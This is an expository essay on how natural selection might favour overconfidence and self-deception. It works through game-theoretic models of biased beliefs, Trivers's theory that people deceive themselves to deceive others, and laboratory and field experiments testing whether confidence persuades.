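The best bias depends on the rival's. Against a rival who overrates the return by τ, the best bias is (6 − τ)/4. This is 1.5 against an accurate rival and less against an overconfident one, whose extra effort leaves less to compete for. Suppose a population starts with every bias from −1 to 3. Whatever mix of rivals they meet, players with a bias below 0.75 earn less than those at 0.75, and players above 1.75 earn less than those at 1.75. Once these extreme types die out, the same reasoning narrows the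 range to 1.06–1.31, then to 1.17–1.23, and eventually to 1.2.

At a bias of 1.2, each side puts in 2.4 and earns 2.88, less than the 4 each would earn if both were accurate. An accurate newcomer earns only 2.56, because her rivals put in 2.8 against her 1.6, knowing that she will yield.

### Why selection almost never settles on zero bias

A slight bias affects its holder's payoff directly, by moving her effort away from the best reply, and indirectly, by changing her rival's effort. If one player in the effort game overrates her return by 0.1 and the other is accurate, she puts in 2.067 and he cuts back to 1.967. Had he stayed at 2, her mistake would have lowered her payoff by 0.0044. His cutting back raises it by 0.069, about 15 times as much. With a bias of 0.01, the gain is about 150 times the loss, because the gain shrinks tenfold and the loss a hundredfold. The loss shrinks faster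 because payoffs are nearly flat near the best reply.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. It covers games with smooth payoffs in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and know each other's biases. The bias can be any distortion that varies in degree on either side of zero, such as from underrating to overrating one's returns, or from spite to altruism. For "generic" combinations of game and type of distortion, a player with some non-zero degree of distortion earns more against an undistorted opponent than an undistorted player would, and selection does not bring the population to zero distortion.

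"Generic" here means that exceptions to the theorem are possible but have probability zero, like picking exactly one half when choosing a number at random between 0 and 1. A combination that is not an exception also remains so after a small enough change in its payoffs.

The theorem assumes only that types with higher average payoffs grow faster than types with lower ones, for example by having more offspring or attracting more imitators. The proof also assumes a very large population in which every degree of bias is present at the start. If such a population approached zero bias, nearly everyone would face nearly accurate opponents. Against them, a small bias in the right direction earns more than accuracy, so it would spread again.

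The stable bias can be non-zero but negligible, which weakens the result's support for overconfidence. If a rival's effort lowered one's return by a tenth as much as one's own effort does, the stable bias in the effort game would be 0.014 on a return of 6. In a finite population, chance could easily outweigh an advantage that small.

The theorem also does not give the direction of the bias. In the companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues derive the direction for symmetric games from how each side's effort affects the other. In the effort game, selection favours overrating one's returns because a rival's effort is harmful and one's own effort makes him reduce it. Selection also favours overrating in joint work, where a partner's effort helps and one's own effort makes him try harder. Suppose each partner earns *x*_i(6 + *x*_j/2 − *x*_i). Accurate partners put in 4 and earn 16, while partners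 with the stable bias of 0.55 earn 16.7, so the shared bias makes both better off in this example. If a rival's effort were harmful and one's own effort provoked more of it, selection would favour underrating one's returns.

Where selection favours extra effort, the trait behind it need not be overconfidence. The companion paper also considers players who judge their returns correctly but care about their rival's payoff. If a rival's effort lowers a player's return by a fifth as much as the player's own effort does, the stable trait is mild spite, meaning that a player will give up 1 unit of payoff if the rival loses more than 11. Spiteful players then put in 2.750 and overconfident players at their own stable bias put in 2.752, so an observer could hardly tell them apart by their effort. Unbiased players put in 2.727.

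### Misjudging the opponent

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, let players misjudge what their opponent is doing. In the effort game this leads to the same behaviour, because a player who underrates her rival's effort by 1.5 also overrates her return by 1.5. Heller and Winter look for pairs of biases that are best replies to one another. In Hawk-Dove games and in output competition between firms, these biases are wishful, and each player thinks the opponent is less aggressive than he really is.

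They also show that a stubborn player and an accurate one can coexist in any game. In the effort game, the stubborn player always expects her rival to put in nothing, so she puts in 3. Her accurate rival puts in 1.5, and neither could gain by adopting another belief.

As in the Hawk-Dove game, stability depends on which alternatives the modeller allows, and it is harder to achieve when every possible preference is allowed. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other symmetric outcome would give everyone a higher payoff. Their result is for games with a finite number of actions, but similar reasoning applies to the effort game. A newcomer that puts in 1.5 with its own kind and 2.4 with everyone else can spread in a population of overconfident players, because it earns 2.88 against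 a resident, as another resident would, and 4.5 against its own kind. The bias of 1.2 is therefore stable only against other misjudgements of the return.

### A contest in which no bias pays

Unbiased beliefs do survive in one familiar contest. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 16, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each pays for its own effort. Rivals with accurate beliefs each put in 4 and earn 4 on average. If one raised her effort to 4.4, the other's best reply would fall only from 4 to 3.99, whereas in the effort game the same increase would make a rival cut back by 0.2.

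The rival barely responds, so nothing makes up for the overconfident player's mistake. Against an accurate rival, a player who overrates the prize by 10% earns 3.991, and one who overrates it by 50% earns 3.84. Underrating the prize also lowers the player's payoff. An accurate population can therefore resist these biases even though everyone can see them.

This exception depends on the two sides being equal. If one side values the prize more, extra effort by that favourite makes the underdog cut back, whereas extra effort by the underdog makes the favourite try harder. The favourite therefore gains by being keener than the facts justify, and the underdog by being less keen. Heller and Winter predict that both sides in such contests will be pessimistic, each overestimating the other's effort. This belief makes the favourite try harder and the underdog ease off. The favourite's extra effort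 comes from overrating her rival, which is the reverse of what Johnson and Fowler mean by overconfidence.

The theorem also doesn't cover contests with only two options, such as claiming a resource or leaving it. A tiny bias usually leaves such a choice unchanged, so rivals have no reason to behave differently. A large bias might still be beneficial, but this has to be checked separately for each game.

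### When rivals can't see the bias

All these gains require opponents to know about the bias. Suppose that everyone in the effort game overrates the return by 1.2 but nobody can see anyone else's belief. Everyone puts in 2.4 and expects others to do the same. A newcomer with accurate beliefs puts in 1.8 and earns 3.24, while the residents earn 2.88 against each other. If the residents could recognise her, they would put in 2.8 against her. The table compares the two cases, again calculated from the rules of the game.

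| Payoff to | Visible bias, accurate rival | Visible bias, biased rival | Hidden bias, accurate population | Hidden bias, biased population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate player | 4 | 2.56 | 4 | 3.24 |
| Player who overrates her return by 1.2 | 4.48 | 2.88 | 3.64 | 2.88 |

The overconfident player earns more in both columns when opponents can see the bias. If they can't, the accurate player does, so the bias dies out.

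Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when nobody can observe anyone's type, preferences that track one's own real payoff resist small invasions by other preferences in essentially any standard setting, provided that the society forms many separate groups of players. In many settings, these preferences take over from any starting point. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) also found that selection leads to self-interested preferences when preferences are private and people meet at random.

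This conclusion depends on players meeting at random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied private preferences in populations where similar types are more likely to meet. The stable preference mixes self-interest with a wish to do what would be right if everyone did the same. In the effort game, that means putting in 1.5, since two players who both do so earn 4.5 each. A hidden distortion can therefore survive when similar types tend to meet, but this one makes people put in less effort.

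Selection favours a smaller bias when opponents can see it only some of the time than when they always can. Heifetz and colleagues model this by letting players see each other's types in only some encounters. By their formula, the stable bias in the effort game falls from 1.2 to 0.63 when it is hidden in half of all encounters, and to 0.13 when it is hidden in nine in ten. The formula is the same if the bias is always visible but players spend an equal share of their time on tasks with no rival, because a bias that no rival sees only distorts the player's own choices. An animal that uses one estimate of its strength both to confront rivals and to escape predators would therefore evolve a smaller exaggeration than one that only fights.

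Observing an opponent's bias imperfectly is less of a problem for these models than not observing it at all. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues also analyse a version of the effort game in which each player sees the other's bias with a random error of limited size. The population still does not converge on accuracy. They could not extend the theorem to noisy observation in general, because such games usually have many equilibria and there is no theoretical basis for choosing among them.

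Opponents who meet repeatedly may not need to see the belief. Suppose two players each start with an effort of 2 and respond only to the other's last move. If one overrates her return by 1.5, she raises her effort to 2.75, he replies with 1.63, she goes to 2.94, he drops to 1.53, and they soon reach 3 and 1.5. The objection is therefore weaker for neighbours or group members who compete many times than for strangers. But an accurate and patient player could also hold her effort at 3, knowing that her rival would raise his if she lowered hers. Repetition lets her commit to that effort and so gain most of what the false belief achieves.

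### Whether experience would correct the bias

Repeated contests also give the overconfident player evidence against her belief. At the stable bias of 1.2, she expects to earn 5.76 and gets 2.88. Heifetz and colleagues reply that people who update their beliefs properly would lose the advantage, so selection favours those who cling to their views. This explains why stubbornness might spread in their model, but the model also depends on people being stubborn. Heller and Winter suggest that learning corrects beliefs when the evidence is decisive or the mistake is harmful, and may reinforce beliefs that benefit the holder by changing how others behave.

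In more recent work, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober 2020, revised 2022) gives each type a model of the situation that may be wrong, and its members fit that model to their own experience by Bayes' rule. In the paper's example, two firms compete over output, and their managers may misperceive what information each side has. This misperception can benefit managers who infer from experience how strongly prices respond to output, but harm those whose belief about it is fixed. He and Libgober also find that, in some cases, a wrong model can displace the correct one only if the people who hold it learn from data. Learning then helps the bias persist, because people with a wrong model draw different conclusions from the data and so behave differently.

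### Evidence for beliefs that serve a strategic purpose

There is little direct evidence that biased beliefs change how opponents behave. Heller and Winter argue that some sources of bias also make it visible, such as passionate adherence to an ideology, reliance on one-sided news, or a narcissistic personality. They cite an experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang in which players predicted their opponents' moves less accurately than outside observers did, and with a systematic bias. Playing a game may therefore distort beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show that the distortion influenced opponents or benefited the players.

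Heller and Winter's theory also predicts more cooperation in games where one player's effort encourages the other's than in games where it discourages the other's effort. Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens found this pattern in the laboratory, but players with accurate beliefs who like cooperating could behave the same way. A better test would vary whether opponents can see a player's confidence, then check whether they give way and whether the confident player ends up with more.

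If accurate players could fake the signs of confidence without losing fitness, opponents would learn to ignore those signs. But Heifetz and colleagues find that when faking lowers fitness, a smaller real bias survives, and players outwardly exaggerate it.

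## Trivers's theory that we deceive ourselves to deceive others

Rivals can't observe a person's beliefs directly, only their effects on voice, face and behaviour. The biologist Robert Trivers thought these effects give liars away, and he first linked this to self-deception in a sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He reasoned that if animals deceive one another, selection should favour animals that spot deception. This should in turn favour a degree of self-deception, which keeps some facts and motives unconscious so that the deceiver does not betray them. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, thought Trivers's sentence might hold more insight for its length than any other in the social sciences.

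Trivers developed the idea in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000). He thought an animal living alone was very unlikely to benefit from misrepresenting the world to itself. An animal living among others of its kind could benefit, because deceiving itself could hide its deception of them more deeply. He imagined lying to an audience about something it cared about. People could look for signs of the lie in his eyes, his voice and, if they could reach, the sweat on his palms. If he were unaware of the deceit, those signs would be missing.

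Trivers found examples in his own life. He realized from his full pockets that he had been stealing pens, chalk and lighters for at least 40 years without noticing, and he once took a school principal's keys off the desk between them. He wrote that husbands and wives may agree that one of them is a long-suffering altruist and the other is selfish, but disagree about which is which. He also applied the idea to fights, where two animals sizing each other up should attend to how motivated the other seems and how highly it seems to rate itself. Selective forgetting can raise both an animal's motivation and its opinion of itself.

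Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) gave the fullest statement of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries by other researchers. Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, from the same year, extended the theory to air disasters, religion, the family and war. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* summarises the book as saying that selection rewards cunning, but every contestant also has to deal with the cunning of others.

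The argument runs as follows:

- People can gain by deceiving others.
- Those who deceive knowingly show signs of it, because lying is stressful and takes mental effort.
- Other people notice the signs, which makes the deceit less likely to work.
- Someone who sincerely believes the falsehood does not show them.
- The gain from being more convincing exceeds the loss from acting on a false belief.

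Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception spares people the effort of lying, and that others may retaliate less if they discover the deception.

### Biased evidence instead of a lie to oneself

Suppose a boxer wants a rival to withdraw from a bout. If he knows he lost most of his practice rounds and says he won them, he is lying. If he has never faced a good opponent and assumes he is the best in town, he is ignorant. He is self-deceived, in von Hippel and Trivers's sense, if he stops counting rounds once he is ahead, blames his losses on a sore hand, and remembers his wins better than his losses.

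Treating self-deception as a bias in handling evidence is meant to avoid an old paradox. A liar knows the truth and his victim does not, so a person who lies to himself would seem to have to believe something he knows is false. The boxer doesn't have to do this, because his bias can stop him from forming the accurate belief. Von Hippel and Trivers also point to separations within the mind, such as between conscious and unconscious memories, which would let a person hold the truth in one form and a falsehood in another.

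Some commentators thought this used the term "self-deception" too broadly. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, reserved it for people who act to avoid learning what they don't want to know, and called selective or misleading handling of evidence "self-bias". Under Pinker's stricter definition, a system deceives itself only if it holds both an accurate and an inaccurate representation of the same thing, and the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. A thermostat that reads too high is therefore wrong but doesn't deceive itself. Pinker accepted that the need to fool others could explain this odd arrangement, in which people show others the inflated self-image while the accurate one keeps them in touch with reality.

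The dispute matters because the falsehood does more harm under one arrangement than the other. A boxer with an accurate view of his ability somewhere in his mind could boast sincerely and still decline a bout he would lose, whereas one who never formed an accurate view will take the bout. Trivers's diagram from 2000, which places the truth in the unconscious mind and the falsehood in the conscious one, is closer to Pinker's version. But in their response to the commentaries, von Hippel and Trivers denied that self-deception requires two representations.

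One experiment seems to show people holding true and false information at once. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and measured their skin conductance, which jumps when people hear themselves. Some participants denied their own voice and others claimed someone else's, but according to Trivers, their skin responses correctly distinguished the voices in each case. Almost all of those who denied their own voice later denied having made the mistake. When the experimenters made people feel bad about themselves, those people started denying their own voices, as if they were shrinking their self-presentation to match.

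Yet the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Trivers mentions other work suggesting that familiar voices also produce a larger skin response than strangers' voices, so a larger response may show only that a voice is familiar, not whose it is. The deniers also had the largest skin responses to every voice. Trivers took this as a sign that denial requires heightened arousal. If so, it is awkward for his theory, because arousal is one of the signs of deception that self-deception is supposed to remove.

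Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asked why unconscious robots would misinform themselves in order to misinform others, and concluded that the real problem was to explain what consciousness does. But the theory can work without consciousness, provided that stored information affects behaviour in ways others can detect. If a robot's movements changed whenever its display contradicted its stored records, other robots could learn to spot the change, and it would deceive them better if its records were false too.

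### How much liars give away

The evidence that liars give themselves away is weaker than the theory suggests. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in which people judged whether others were lying. The judges identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements, for an average of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who sincerely believes a falsehood should look like someone telling the truth, so sincerity would lower the chance of being disbelieved by only 8 percentage points, from 47% to 39%.

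Poor detection in these experiments still counts against the premise, even if deceivers have become so good at self-deception that their lies are hard to detect. The liars in such experiments usually lie on instruction and know it, so the theory expects them to be the easiest to catch.

A better defence is that the experiments are unlike ordinary life. The judges mostly watch strangers lie about things that matter little, and usually can't question them. Spouses and neighbours know each other's habits, have more to lose and can check the facts later. But checking the facts exposes a sincere falsehood as easily as a lie, so only familiarity and higher stakes give people a reason to deceive themselves.

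As a rough calculation, suppose a weak claimant gains 10 if others believe he is strong, loses 10 if they don't, and gets 0 if he admits his weakness. The stakes are invented, but the chances of disbelief are Bond and DePaulo's. The table leaves out the effort of lying and any harm from acting on the false belief.

| The weak claimant | Others punish sincere error as much as lying | Others punish sincere error half as much |
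|---|---|---|
| Admits his weakness | 0 | 0 |
| Lies about his strength | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Believes that he is strong | 2.2 | 4.15 |

With equal punishment, the false belief yields 1.6 more than the lie, so it is better than lying if the harm it does elsewhere is less than 1.6 plus the effort of lying. If others punish sincere false claims half as severely as lies, the advantage rises to 3.55, so in this example leniency adds slightly more than concealment does.

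Leniency toward self-deceivers is plausible where people punish deceit itself. Trivers, for example, could be honestly surprised when caught with the principal's keys. Leniency is much less plausible in a fight over a resource, because a rival who doubts the claim attacks, and the injury is the same whether or not the claimant was bluffing. The sincere claimant may do worse, because he believes he is strong and stays to fight when the rival hits back, while a bluffer who knows he is weak can run.

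### Guilt, and an audience inside the head

Selection could reduce leaking in other ways, for example by producing calmer liars. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ask why psychopathy isn't universal if a glib performance is so valuable. They answer that von Hippel and Trivers left out the moral discomfort of deceiving. On this view, self-deception lets people mislead others without thinking less of themselves. They cite a joke that the Victorian politician Gladstone always had a card up his sleeve but thought the Lord had put it there.

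*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) explains how self-deception could work through self-signalling, in which people try to convince themselves that they have some desirable trait. In this model, one subsystem of the mind produces statements and another interprets them, and the two can share information only through outward behaviour. The model distinguishes three kinds of belief. Deep belief drives a person's actions, including what he says, but is largely hidden from him. Stated belief is what he says, and experienced belief determines how he feels after saying it. He attempts self-deception when his statement differs from his deep belief, and succeeds if his feelings match the statement.

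Self-deception can fail because the interpreting subsystem may discount flattering statements as self-serving, though it need not discount pessimistic ones, which have no obvious ulterior motive. A person may then keep affirming his own worth without believing it, because admitting doubt would so damage his self-esteem.

If this account is right, boasting is poor evidence of overconfidence. A boxer who says he is unbeatable may not be certain of it, and his deep belief may keep him out of the ring. Likewise, people who rate themselves above average on questionnaires may not really believe it. McKay and colleagues add that some people with crushing doubts still appear confident, and that others convince themselves but nobody else. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, such cases should be exceptions, since people who can't deceive themselves should generally be poor at deceiving others. In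 2011 McKay and colleagues called the evolutionary hypothesis "almost entirely speculative" because few researchers had tested it.

Another commentator, Louisa Egan, argued that self-deception benefits people by itself and need not have evolved to deceive others. In 2000, Trivers had similarly suggested that a positive outlook may be useful even to nonsocial animals, though he wondered whether to call it self-deception or merely optimism.

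Pinker rejected this extension for the same reason as Kurzban. If there is nobody to deceive, lowering the threshold for acting works as well as inflating a belief, and it doesn't distort other decisions. An inflated belief can do more when there is an audience, because the audience reacts to the belief as well as the action. Pinker therefore accepted Trivers's theory where there is someone to deceive, but thought psychologists applied it too freely to happiness, optimism and self-motivation.

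### When rivals stop trusting confidence

An audience that reacts to confidence can also learn to distrust it. Suppose 20 of every 100 claimants are strong and 80 are weak, and a rival would beat any weak claimant and lose to any strong one. With the earlier prize of 2 and injury of −4, the rival fights only if its chance of winning exceeds two thirds. Strong claimants always appear confident, as do any weak ones who have convinced themselves that they are strong.

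If 30 of the weak claimants have convinced themselves they are strong, 50 claimants appear confident, of whom 20 are strong. The rival would beat a confident claimant 60% of the time, so it gives way. If 50 of the weak have convinced themselves, the rival's chance of winning rises to 71% and it fights. Self-deception stops working once more than 40 of the 80 weak claimants deceive themselves, because rivals then fight and the weak claimants get hurt.

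In this example, the rival can be certain that a claimant is sincere and still fight him, because sincerity shows only what the claimant believes. Self-deception works against an audience that looks for signs of lying, but not against one that knows how often confident people are wrong. The theory therefore requires either that false confidence stays fairly rare or that audiences are slow to learn how common it is.

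False confidence might persist even after audiences adjust for it. McKay and colleagues describe how signallers exaggerate and receivers discount the signals, until the exaggeration is futile but still burdensome. If every job applicant overstates her ability by 2 points and every employer subtracts 2, nobody is fooled. An applicant who tells the truth now looks 2 points worse than she is, so she has to exaggerate too. This explains why boasting is common, but it doesn't require boasters to believe what they say.

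### Models of self-deception and bluffing

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran objected that self-deception does more harm than good. A person who hides food from her neighbours, and convinces herself that it is somewhere else, will go hungry. Byrne and Kurland (2001) took up his dispute with Trivers in *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game*. They adapted Marvin Minsky's picture of a mind made of separate modules, in which one part can be misinformed while another is not. Such a mind could in principle avoid the problem Ramachandran described, provided that the part that fetches the food has the accurate information.

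We can learn more about the audience from Li and colleagues' simulation, in which players on a network can be overconfident and can also bluff. Each player has a fixed strength between 0 and 1. He rates himself at his strength plus his overconfidence, and rivals see his strength plus his bluff. He claims the resource if his self-rating exceeds the strength his rival displays, after an adjustment that makes the whole population more or less ready to fight. When both claim, the stronger wins.

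In this model, bluffing never harms a player in a single meeting. It can make a rival hold back, so that the bluffer takes the prize without a fight, and it does not make the bluffer more likely to claim the prize himself. Overconfidence leads a player into fights, some of which he loses. This probably explains why Li and colleagues found that bluffing always evolved to a higher level than overconfidence. Without punishment, the players who bluffed least disappeared first, and more overconfident players did better only after that.

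Overconfidence is useful in the model because it offsets other people's bluffs. If everyone bluffs by 0.5, a player of strength 0.8 sees a rival of strength 0.6 as 1.1. He backs down from this weaker rival if he rates himself accurately, but if he is overconfident by 0.5, he rates himself at 1.3 and claims the prize. If everyone has both biases at 0.5, they cancel, and the stronger player takes the prize without a fight. But a player who rated himself accurately and subtracted 0.5 from his rivals' displayed strength would make the same choices, so the overconfidence in the model could equally be scepticism about others.

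In Li and colleagues' model, the loser of a fight may also be exposed, which drops his overconfidence and bluff to the lowest levels in the population. Because the weaker player loses, exposure falls mostly on the weak, and the strong end up with more of both biases. When the researchers raised the maximum level of overconfidence, exposure limited overconfidence but had little effect on bluffing.

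Players in this model take a rival's display at face value, apart from the adjustment that everyone shares, and nothing distinguishes a bluff from real strength. A player's belief about himself also doesn't affect how strong he looks. Li and colleagues call overconfidence a form of self-deception, but in their model it doesn't help anyone deceive others, so their result is not evidence for Trivers's mechanism.

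Juan Camilo Ramírez and James Marshall added that mechanism to Johnson and Fowler's contest in 2015. They assumed that bluffing reduces an individual's fitness less if it also deceives itself, and found that selection then favours doing both. The result depends heavily on this assumption, so the experiments have to establish whether sincere belief makes deception easier.

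## Experiments on self-deception and persuasion

According to Trivers's theory, people deceive themselves more when they expect to have to persuade someone, and this self-deception makes them more persuasive. Researchers can test these two claims separately.

Self-deception and persuasion are both easy to test badly. People who say they did well on a quiz may only be boasting, so researchers should ask them in private and pay them for accurate answers. Confident people may also be better looking, more outgoing or better at the task, so comparing them with doubtful people reveals little about the effect of confidence. To isolate that effect, researchers have to raise confidence in a randomly chosen group.

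### Choosing flattering evidence

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, asked participants to argue for a particular view of a man they knew only from short videos, which they could stop watching at any time. Those who had to make him sound likeable stopped sooner if the early videos showed him favourably. They also came to like him more, and readers found their essays more convincing.

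This fits von Hippel and Trivers's idea that self-deception works through biased handling of evidence. But researchers cannot pay participants for accurate judgments of how likeable a stranger is, because there is no correct answer. The experiment also varied what people had to argue, not how convinced they were. Someone who has seen mostly flattering videos has better material for a flattering essay, whether or not she believes it.

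In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) chose a topic that does have a correct answer, people's own scores on a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. They recruited 600 Americans online and gave them two tasks in random order. In one, participants wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well on the quiz. In the other, they estimated their score and rank, and could earn up to $2 for each estimate if it was more accurate than other people's. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first.

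People who wrote the essay first estimated their score at 23.2 on average, compared with 22.5 for people who made their estimates first. Their actual scores were almost identical, at 23.8 and 23.9. The paper's rank test gives a p-value of 0.045, but the gap between the average estimates is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is weak evidence. The essay writers also thought they had beaten 73% of the others, compared with 70% for the other group. Both groups underestimated their scores and overestimated their rank, so the prospect of persuading made people's score estimates more accurate and their rank estimates less accurate.

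Because the essay came before the estimate, the writing itself might have raised people's confidence. The evidence they chose beforehand is a better sign of what they wanted to believe. About a third of the online participants could pick ten quiz questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. Soldà and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 100 students in an Australian laboratory.

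| | Online, estimate first | Online, essay first | Laboratory, estimate first | Laboratory, essay first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the whole quiz | 79% | 80% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct answers among the ten chosen | 67% | 80% | 62% | 75% |
| Actual score | 23.8 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| Estimated score | 22.4 | 23.7 | 18.5 | 20.2 |

Both online and in the laboratory, people about to write an essay saw better results than people about to make an estimate. Online, however, the essay writers' results on the ten questions they checked almost exactly matched their performance on the whole quiz. The people aiming for accuracy there checked questions they had found hard, which made their sample unrepresentative. The essay writers only picked questions that made their performance look better than it was, and only overestimated their scores, in the laboratory.

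Soldà and colleagues also predicted that the gap in confidence would widen as people got more freedom to choose their feedback, but they found no clear evidence that it did. This freedom may therefore matter less to the final belief than the theory suggests, although with about 200 people in each online condition, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Confidence before an interview

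Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, measured beliefs before any persuasion took place. In a Munich laboratory, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had finished in the top two of their group. The control group did not yet know about the interviews.

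Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two by naming the probability at which a lottery for €3 would be as attractive as winning €3 for a top-two finish. The computer drew the lottery's probability of winning at random and gave them whichever option their answer favoured, so an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning the money.

The contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average and the control group at 57.8%, when the accurate average was 50%. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.049). *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the published version, reports that it is no longer significant at the 5% level without one control participant, who had put the chance at 5%. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with another 400 people and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. Across both experiments, expecting an interview raised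 confidence by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 9).

The payment scheme made truthful answers the best strategy, but the incentive was tiny. If every probability was equally likely to be drawn, someone who overstated her chances by 4.2 points lost about a quarter of a cent on average, because a small misstatement rarely changes which option she gets and matters little when it does. Contestants could have inflated their private answers to warm up for the interview. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested a related explanation, that people wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for it.

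In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side of the motion. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted despite an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy. An earlier version (2019) also found that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that suited their side.

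The result is more striking because the debaters were experienced and knew their sides had been assigned at random. But it concerns their opinions about public questions, not their own ability. Their opinions may also have changed as a side effect of preparing. Someone who has spent time thinking of reasons for one side has more of those reasons in mind, and will lean towards that side unless she allows for how she came by them. Failing to make this allowance counts as self-deception on von Hippel and Trivers's definition, but the failure need not exist for the purpose of persuading others.

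### Whether conviction persuades

The same Munich experiment tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a coloured ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball, and the others had a 25% chance. The ball was real evidence of a contestant's rank, so it changed people's beliefs. But among contestants who had done equally well, only luck determined who got good news.

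In the interview, contestants could say only one sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two, and couldn't mention the ball. Each employer interviewed four contestants and estimated each one's chance of being in the top two, with a €10 prize to encourage accuracy. A black ball raised a contestant's rating by 5.65 points out of 100, after controlling for whether the contestant was in the top two. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculate that each extra point of private confidence added 0.32 points to the rating. This is good causal evidence that sincere confidence persuades strangers, at least in interactions lasting a few seconds.

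Part of the gain came from more confident contestants claiming higher chances. But confidence still added 0.29 points to the rating among contestants who claimed the same chance, which suggests that employers also reacted to faces, voices or manner, as Trivers's theory requires. This estimate is less secure than the main result because nobody randomised what contestants said.

Deliberate exaggeration seems to have worked about as well as sincere overconfidence. Most contestants claimed higher chances than they privately believed, and each extra point they claimed was associated with a rating 0.28 points higher. Employers had little information and no way to punish a false claim, so a contestant could gain by lying, by believing an inflated claim, or both.

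The two Munich results also imply that the total benefit of self-deception is small. If expecting an interview raises confidence by 4.2 points, and each point of confidence raises the rating by 0.32, self-deception adds about 1.3 points out of 100. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for this benefit directly in a follow-up experiment, telling 100 contestants about the interviews before measuring their beliefs and another 100 only afterwards. They expected the first group to go in more confident and do better, but it did no better. By the end of the interviews the difference in confidence had almost gone, perhaps because the second group grew more confident as soon as they heard about the interviews. That would fit the theory, but the experiment still has no comparison in which self-deceivers beat people who hadn't deceived themselves.

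It is also unclear whether a more skilful audience would respond in the same way. In a third of the sessions of the first experiment, employers took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. These employers' ratings tracked contestants' real performance and did not rise with contestants' private confidence. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because just 7 of the 48 contestants in those sessions drew a ball that misrepresented their rank, too few to separate the effects of confidence and ability.

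The essays give weaker support. Online readers guessed that people who wrote their essay first had scored 22.4, against 21.8 for the others. In the laboratory the gap was about one point but not statistically significant, and readers did not rate the essays as more convincing in either setting. Soldà and colleagues estimate that, among people who chose their own feedback, each additional question writers believed they had answered correctly raised readers' guesses by 0.63. They acknowledge that this estimate relies on the restrictive assumption that the order of the tasks affected readers only through the writer's confidence. But a writer who had checked easier questions could impress readers by reporting that she got eight out of ten right, even if she doubted herself. In the abstract of the published paper, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence on persuasion "suggestive".

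Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for the same link outside the laboratory. According to Pursuit's *People Who Lie to Themselves are Better at Lying to Others*, 72 students rated their own ability and their classmates' on the first day of a course. Measured against their final marks, 40% were overconfident, 45% underconfident and 15% accurate. Classmates overrated the overconfident students and underrated the underconfident ones.

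Lamba and Nityananda presented this as the first direct test of Trivers's hypothesis in a real-world setting, but they did not randomise anything. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that in data like these, traits such as beauty or extraversion could cause both the confidence and the good impression, or the good impression could cause the confidence.

Another difficulty is that chance variation in the final marks would create some association between students' errors about themselves and their classmates' errors about them, even if nobody deceived themselves. Suppose a student and his classmates all reasonably expect him to get 65, but he falls ill and gets 55. He then seems overconfident by 10 points, and his classmates seem to have overrated him by 10. If luck instead brings him 75, he seems underconfident and underrated. It is also odd, if people inflate their self-image to impress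 others, that slightly more students were underconfident than overconfident.

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, had people lie to one another in an interactive game and found that the good liars were not especially self-deceptive. This counts against a general link between a self-deceptive personality and a talent for lying. It is less damaging to Trivers's theory, because players in such a game know they are lying and have no chance to form the sincere belief that might help them deceive others.

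### From a present-day effect to an evolved one

The experiments make it likely that people grow somewhat more confident when they have something to gain by persuading others, and that strangers are more easily persuaded by confident people. Natural selection could have produced this ability, but people could also learn it, for example by noticing in job interviews that confidence makes a good impression. In the Munich follow-up, news of the interviews raised confidence more among people who thought confidence helps in an interview, although this difference was only marginally significant. Either a learned habit or an evolved capacity that responds to what people have learned would produce this pattern.

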